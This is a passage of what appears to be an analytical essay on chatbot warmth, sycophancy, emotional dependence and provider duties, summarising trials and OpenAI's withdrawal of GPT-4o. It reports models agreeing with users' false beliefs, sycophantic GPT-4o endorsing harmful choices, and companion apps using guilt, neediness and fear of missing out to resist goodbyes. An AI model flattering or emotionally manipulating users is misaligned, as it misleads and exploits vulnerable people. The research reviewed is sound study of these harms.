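The users were simulated and the models small (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and OpenAI has not reported any such targeting in GPT-4o. The experiment is still a reason to distrust averages. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many real people are susceptible, but 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would have been 10 million. An A/B test that measures whether users on the whole like a new version would count susceptible users' approval in its favor. Persistent memory could provide the cues for identifying these users, a possibility that Williams and colleagues raise.

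### Training five models to be warmer

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts don't show whether a warmer style alone makes a model less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated the effect of style in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. They instructed it to preserve every factual detail while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. The instructions are printed in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

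They then fine-tuned five finished models, training them a little further on the warm replies. Four were open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o. The original and warm versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. All the questions had checkable answers, and the models replied in free text, as they would to a real user.

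The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The original models had been wrong 4 to 35% of the time, so the average relative increase in the error rate was about 60%. The abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, so the averages are safer to quote.

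Next, the researchers added a sentence to each question. In it, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the chatbot or said how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also said they believed a wrong answer. The gap between the warm and original models depended heavily on what the researchers had added.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
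|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any of three emotions (sadness, anger, happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own, so sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm model sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a more dangerous example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may start commenting on how interesting coughing is.

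Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which people who want to comfort someone often avoid contradicting them. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. If either is right, making a model warmer also makes it more reluctant to disagree.

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on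 the knowledge test, so a company that ran only those standard tests would have found little wrong with them.

The experiment tested models that were always warm, whereas affect adaptation makes a system warmer when it detects distress. That could be worse, because the system would become warmer when the user is sad, which is when warmth reduces accuracy most. The effect could also be milder, since most adaptive products probably rely on instructions instead of retraining. When the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, but less than with retraining and not consistently. In one model, it still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

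### Whether warmth is really to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and added a version that kept the chatbot's original replies, a comparison the Oxford study lacked. Three small models trained on the original replies also got worse, often by at least as much as those trained on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% with or without the warm rewriting. On school mathematics, it fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose slightly with the warm ones.

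Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained on the same kind of conversations without such damage. Model size may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the one model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford study had 8 billion. Larger models may be unharmed by the mismatch but still perform worse after warmth training.

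Some of the results from Shi and colleagues also count against warmth. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that matched the topics of the tests more closely, and wrote two versions of it. One was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm in examples meant to counter sycophancy. They measured how often the models stayed honest under pressure to contradict their own beliefs. Uniform warmth lowered the score in all three models, in Llama's case from 50% to 27%. With the varied tone, Llama scored 42% and Qwen3-8B rose from 31% to 51%.

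Varying the tone by subject is the most practical remedy so far, but only a partial one. It reduced Llama's sycophancy, but the model still took the user's side in about 90% of the test questions. The uniformly warm models also came across as more empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons, so a company that adopts the varied tone may lose some of the warmth its customers like. The training also assigned a tone to each subject, but a real message can ask a medical question and plead for help at the same time.

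Models can also make the opposite mistake with such mixed messages, responding to the emotion and neglecting the question. When Shi and colleagues wrapped medical questions in emotional language, the original Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%. Sometimes it pointed the user to crisis support without answering the medical question, which would leave a frightened parent who asked about a child's dose without the information they needed.

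*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate warmth from sycophancy inside a model. Each trait has a direction in the model's internal activity, like the emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. Researchers can push the activity along that direction to strengthen the trait or against it to weaken it. The directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap, so changing one trait this way also changes the other. The method changes the coordinates so that each trait has its own axis, then adjusts the two separately.

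In an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, pushing against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85% to 46% but also cut warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding warmth back in the usual way raised it only to 30%. With the separated axes, warmth reached 42 to 43%, while sycophancy stayed at 51.5%. The method recovered less than half of the lost warmth, but the result suggests that the two traits are at least partly separable. A company that sells a warm chatbot therefore can't assume that flattery is unavoidable, though nobody has yet shown how to remove it from a large model without making the model worse in other ways.

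### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. OpenAI had rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April, but many people loved the version that remained. Protest spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

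*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from those nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something close to one, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many posters objected to having no choice. Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights, though this is only a correlation. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so the percentages describe a vocal group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

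In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. One man had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT over several months, though he always knew she was not real. He said that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her, because she began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox".

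OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It didn't say which users the percentage covered. If it covered all users, 0.1% would be half a million people even at the April 2025 figure of 500 million weekly users. The share was also bound to be small once only paying customers could choose the model.

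Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), but OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Organisations therefore had seven weeks longer than individual users, who were more likely to be grieving. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. However, anyone still using GPT-4o in January had known since August that it might disappear.

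Replika, a companion app, went through something similar in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play. Users described the change as the death of their companion, according to research that Lai reviews. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study as causal evidence that the company's changes to the app's personality damaged users' mental health. Replika's maker had good reason to expect grief because it sold attachment. OpenAI sold a general assistant and had less reason to expect it, at least until May 2025. That month, three months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in its second account of the sycophantic update that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that it would treat this use with great care.

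### What a provider owes people attached to a personality

A duty to keep a personality available for as long as anyone loves it would go too far. GPT-4o is also at the centre of several lawsuits over deaths and delusions, and some of what its admirers missed may have been the same behaviour that hurt others. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If attachment gave users a veto, the most captivating models would be the hardest to withdraw, even if they were dangerous.

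A duty to manage the change carefully is easier to defend. The provider encouraged the attachment, or at least earned money from it, and only the provider knows when the change is coming. Users can't take the personality elsewhere, as the man with the copied companion found. Vecchione and colleagues point out that users also have no say in an update and no record of what it changed.

The precautions take fairly few resources. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after the August change, recommends gradual rollouts, a clearly announced schedule and a short period when both the old and new models are available. A provider could also describe plainly what will feel different and let users save their conversations. Since it knows the date of the switch in advance, it could watch for messages from people in crisis in the days that follow. Running an old model for a few more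 weeks takes computing power, but OpenAI did this for its business customers.

How much notice a provider owes users should depend on the reason for the change. When OpenAI found in April that ChatGPT was endorsing harmful choices, it was right to act overnight, because a month's warning would have prolonged the danger. It described no such emergency in August or the following January. A model that is risky for some users but harmless to most is an intermediate case. Its provider could remove the dangerous behaviour at once and explain what it has done, while keeping the familiar voice for a while. Ogasawara and colleagues have only begun the kind of research needed to show whether the behaviour and the voice can be separated so neatly.

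American negligence law would probably not enforce most of this, because grief over a chatbot rarely counts as damage. A user who was seriously harmed after a chatbot's sudden withdrawal would have a stronger claim, but would still have to show that better notice would have prevented the harm. A statute could require notice, as China's rules already do when a company closes a human-like AI service.

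OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's charm with a control that lets users turn up the warmth, which gives people back some of the choice they complained of losing. But the users who turn it up may well include many who are lonely or sad, and in the Oxford experiment sad users got the least accurate answers from warm models. A provider that offers such a control should test the model at every setting with sad users who are wrong about something important, and tell people if the warmest setting is less reliable.

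## Trials of emotional dependence on chatbots

Unlike the public grief over GPT-4o, a randomised trial can show whether a chatbot's design produces emotional attachment. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the versions. Several research groups have run such trials since 2025. In a negligence claim, the results would matter mainly as evidence of what a company could foresee.

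### How researchers measure dependence

Most studies measure emotional dependence with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used a nine-item scale, scored from 1 to 5, that covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. After a week of daily use, participants averaged 1.45. The scale doesn't show whether the chatbot is replacing contact with other people, so the researchers measured contact with family and friends separately, along with loneliness and compulsive use.

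Questionnaires rely on people noticing their own dependence. A scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes the statement "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI", which someone who has gradually become dependent may sincerely reject. Transcripts can reveal signs of dependence that questionnaires miss. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analysed companion chats in which one user complained that the chatbot had stopped sending gifts and poems, and another was sad to be venting to an AI because they had no one else.

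Companies can search their own logs for signs of emotional dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate could be too low, because it counts only users whose messages showed attachment that week. It could also be too high, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce two-thirds of the total.

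### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, four of whom work at OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own subjects, receive a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or receive an impersonal one each day. The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

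The table gives the main regression coefficients. The two voice columns compare randomly assigned groups. The last column shows how outcomes varied with the time people chose to spend with the chatbot, so it shows only a correlation. Its figures are slopes and can't be compared directly with the others.

| Outcome at four weeks (scale) | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily use |
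|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0–5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The voice effects are small and favour voice, the opposite of what many people would expect from a more human-like product. It is a problem to read them as effects of voice, because the analysis holds daily use constant even though the mode itself changed daily use, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, the analysis compares unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice, which makes text look worse than it is. The advantage of voice also faded among people who used it for longer, and long use of the neutral voice was associated with less human contact and more compulsive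 use than long use of text.

Conversation type also had unexpected effects. People given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects (by 0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. A company that looked for dependence only in personal conversations would therefore miss some of it, perhaps in people who can no longer make a decision without asking ChatGPT. Personal prompts may also have led to less dependence because a set question about gratitude is less absorbing than a subject the user picked.

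The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,539 people joined the trial, so more than 60% dropped out or failed to meet the completion criteria. If people who disliked a version were more likely to leave, the groups were no longer fully comparable by the end.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any human reading them, to look for signs such as pet names, requests for support and expressions of affection. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign. The tenth of users who showed it most did so regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Some users showed these signs more often as the months passed, but a larger number showed no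 change or a decline. Only a minority of the 4,076 survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

In ordinary use of the platform, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where participants did not choose between voice and text, text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want company choose voice. A company that had only its own usage logs might conclude that voice makes people emotional and redesign the wrong feature.

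### Does heavy use make people lonely?

The best-known result of the MIT and OpenAI trial is that heavy users are lonelier, but random assignment supports this finding the least. The researchers set a minimum of five minutes of chatting a day, and participants chose whether to chat longer. Chatting may have kept the heavy users from their friends. They may equally have chatted more because they were already becoming lonelier, or something else, such as a breakup in the second week, may have caused both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which accounts for people who arrived lonely but not for events during the trial such as a breakup.

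Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after the month, and they socialised slightly less. All of them used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused either change.

Taking the chatbot away is a better test of causation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to the services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

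This is evidence that using AI can make people lonelier, but it doesn't support the claim that more hours of use do more harm, because people who used ChatGPT most each day gained no more from stopping than anyone else. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. So AI may make people lonelier by removing small reasons to talk to others, which could happen without any emotional dependence.

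The experiment has weaknesses too. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned $80, while the others earned less than $6. The two-week group's mood and general well-being did not improve measurably.

The evidence on companion chatbots covers a longer period but is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intense use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and they measured use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey. The same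 pattern would appear if losing in-person contact, for example because friends had moved away, lowered users' well-being and led them to keep using the app heavily.

### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

None of these studies varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They wanted versions of the model that differed as little as possible except in how strongly they encouraged a relationship through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user.

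They could have written five different instructions, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. They used a steering vector instead, the kind of push on a model's internal activity that Ogasawara and colleagues applied to warmth. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

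h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original activity, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add one copy of the vector, and the model becomes strongly relationship-seeking. At λ = −1 they subtract one copy, and it becomes cool and formal.

To find v, they built about 16,000 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training left the model itself alone and adjusted only v, so that adding it made the first reply more likely and the second less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. In simplified form, the quantity that training increases is

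log [P(seeking reply with v) / P(seeking reply without v)] − log [P(avoiding reply with v) / P(avoiding reply without v)]

If adding v doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, the score is log 2 − log ½, or log 4. A vector that made both replies more likely by the same factor would score zero, so training can't succeed by making the model more talkative in general.

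In a test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, ratings of its relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on instructions. Sycophancy also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but part of the effect it attributes to relationship-seeking may still come from sycophancy.

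The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses from −1 to 1. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed their own emotional lives or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% completed the trial, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

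People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cooler versions more. Differences in attachment grew instead. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and the gap widened over the month. The gap in people's wish to keep using AI for companionship also widened, reaching about 6 points by the end. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction research.

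The effect on attachment was strongest at a medium dose of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, because the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that relationship-seeking rose every year, with the typical 2025 release at about 0.28. Companies that choose models by how much users like them could therefore end up near the dose that creates the most attachment without intending to. They usually train on ratings from short conversations, when the appeal of relationship-seeking is greatest.

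To measure behavior as well as self-reports, the researchers let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, which took extra time. About 44% did. Participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as people in a separate study of 1,506 were after a single conversation, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The average rate was about the same for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI, so this measure only partly supports the questionnaire results.

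Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They counted someone as showing signs of dependency if that person wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less, which was true of 23% of participants. That number is probably inflated, because sadness rose for everyone in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one, a figure known as the number needed to harm. When people also talked about their emotional lives, it was 11, a difference in risk of about 9 percentage points. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and four weeks is too short to show how often it turns into something serious.

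Memory had almost no effect on attachment, although people clearly noticed it. This is evidence against stored memory being what makes people attached to a chatbot, at least over a month and with written summaries of earlier conversations. It is little evidence about the effect of years of shared history, or about a user like Jonathan Gavalas, whose alleged delusion depended on the chatbot keeping its story consistent. More relevant to his case, a month with a relationship-seeking version raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no such effect.

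Neither this trial nor the MIT one tested adaptation to users' emotions by itself. The engaging voice and the steered model were warmer whatever the user's mood. To isolate adaptation, researchers would have to keep average warmth the same and vary only whether the system responds to that mood.

### Support that begins in ordinary tasks

Most people who confide in a chatbot probably never decided to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the process to friendship at work. Someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions being angry with the recipient, and gets a kind reply, which they remember the next time they are upset. They call this path dependence, where earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder.

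*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* is an argument based on existing evidence, and its main numbers come from the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group given personal prompts, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own subjects, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. The trial assigned participants to groups at random, so these differences are better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, though stated preferences may not match behavior.

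The same numbers support the article's title less well. People who discussed only impersonal subjects hardly changed their preferences, so practical use alone did not turn them towards AI. Preferences changed when the conversation was personal or could become personal. The trial supports the claim that a good experience of support changes later preferences, but the claim that people drift from ordinary tasks into seeking support from AI needs other evidence.

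Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had started using chatbots for work, study or planning and moved to personal matters without noticing. One noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" All of the interviewees already used chatbots for emotional support, so the interviews can't show how many people use ChatGPT for spreadsheets for years and never confide in it.

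A larger trial suggests why people might come to prefer chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people, representative of the American population, discuss personal dilemmas every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or with no chatbot. Those with the affirming version became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with people as before. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot made being understood feel effortless, so interactions with friends seemed less satisfying by comparison. The chatbot's agreeable manner had these effects even though it had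 no memory of earlier conversations.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to require a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and to limit what a system remembers between emotional conversations. The notice would be easy to add and fits the evidence that people don't notice the change, although none of these studies tested whether it would affect their behavior. The memory limit is harder to justify after the British trial's null result for memory. Their proposal to stop rewarding systems for time spent and return visits has better support, because that trial showed a clear gap between short-term appeal and long-term benefit.

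### Relief, and the cost of taking it away

Chatbots comfort people. In the British trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved users' mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cooler ones did. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companion apps reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard, and Fang and colleagues mention research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. Vecchione's interviewees valued being able to talk at any hour, without being judged or wearing out their friends.

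So far, longer trials have not found that the relief lasts. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who had talked about their feelings ended slightly worse off than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but that may be because the policy debates did some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, which also found that a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness.

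UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 new students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed as an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

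The trials don't show that lonely people should lose their chatbots. The researchers gave the students a partner, and the people who gave up AI for two weeks mostly had colleagues and relatives to ask, but many lonely people have no such support. Some of Vecchione's interviewees had stopped therapy because they couldn't afford it or had lost their insurance, and one said of having someone to talk to, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." Taking a chatbot away from someone like this might leave them with nothing, and the trials can't rule that out because they averaged results over people with ordinary social lives. What looks like dependence can also be a sensible way to cope while waiting for care.

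A provider can make a chatbot less relationship-seeking without withdrawing it. In the British trial, people rated the cooler versions just as helpful as the relationship-seeking ones and liked them more as time went on. But 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. A moderately reserved chatbot that still listens would avoid both emotional dependence and this effect, and it is the sort of safer alternative a claimant would point to in a design-defect lawsuit.

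### What a provider can now foresee

In 2024, some outside testers of OpenAI's new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" as testing ended, according to an article carried by the MIT Media Lab. This anecdotal evidence led OpenAI to study attachment, and the results appeared in March 2025. By the end of that year, any provider could read published findings that a warmer manner causes more attachment in some users, that averages hide the small group of users most likely to be affected, and that early ratings overstate how much good the product does.

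Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, and don't require it to have known who would suffer it. Emotional dependence is now foreseeable for general assistants as well as companion apps, since the trials included GPT-4o, a general assistant, and a Llama model that was also one before the researchers steered it. None of these trials recorded a suicide as a result of chatbot use or was designed to estimate the risk, so a claimant would need other evidence that suicide was foreseeable, such as messages in which the user mentioned it.

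Under Learned Hand's formula, the probability of dependence is high enough to matter and most precautions would not be too burdensome, but the loss is usually small. Wanting to talk to a chatbot a little more than one enjoys talking to it is not an injury. The case for precautions rests on the few people who are injured by it, and on the hundreds of millions of users affected by even a slight change in the default personality.

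OpenAI published the 0.15% figure itself, so it would find it hard to claim that it did not know such users existed. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more emotionally aware within weeks of publishing that figure. To show that it had also acted on the danger, OpenAI could cite its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which says that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. Whether that was reasonable care would depend partly on whether OpenAI tested the warmer version for emotional dependence over several weeks, as its trial with MIT had done for GPT-4o, or only for bad replies in single conversations.

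It is uncertain whether heavy use causes loneliness, so a claimant can't prove from a correlation that ChatGPT made them lonely. But a company deciding which users to check on doesn't need to know the cause. If the people in the top tenth of use are more often lonely and dependent, for whatever reason, it is sensible to check on them first, and the provider already has the usage records. Many of them will be programmers working to a deadline, so hours of use can justify a closer look or a gentle question, but little more.

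## Companion apps that resist a user's goodbye

Emotional dependence builds up over weeks and rarely shows in a single message. A goodbye is easier to interpret because the user has told the chatbot they want to stop, so a chatbot that tries to keep them talking is working against that decision. Researchers have therefore examined goodbyes for signs of emotional manipulation, which means using a person's feelings to steer their choice in a way that bypasses their judgment, usually for someone else's benefit.

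### What six apps replied

Many people say goodbye to chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 common parting phrases and found that 12 to 23% of conversations contained at least one. Among long conversations, the share could exceed half. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, which a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to exploit.

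The researchers tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They used GPT-4o to simulate the user. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers sorted the replies by hand. They identified six tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

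PolyBuzz's companions used at least one tactic to resist a user's goodbye in 59% of their replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish's companion never used any. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

The users were simulated and had only just met the companion, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit therefore doesn't show how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year. The coding was also broad enough to count "Why? Are you going somewhere?" as pressure, though a friend might well ask it. The 37% measures how often companions resisted a goodbye in any way, and serious manipulation was rarer.

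Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without resistance. A single app isn't enough to tell which of its differences from the others mattered, but the format alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Replika also offers a single supportive companion instead of a cast of characters, and it resisted almost a third of farewells.

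### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a randomly chosen reply, either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

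| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

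The study is best known for finding a 14-fold increase in engagement, measured in messages. The increase looks so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so people weren't staying because they were enjoying themselves. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In the first experiment, anger was associated with more messages but not with more time, which fits people writing back briefly to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back to a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told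 a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt could have a much larger effect on someone who has confided in a companion for months.

The last column of the table suggests that only some of these tactics put customers off the app. Neediness and restraint did, but fear of missing out, which kept them longest, did not. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. The experiment suggests they are slightly better at it than that, since they rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though they apparently didn't hold it against the company. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them. Teaching users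 to recognise the tactic might therefore help.

### Companions that ask for care

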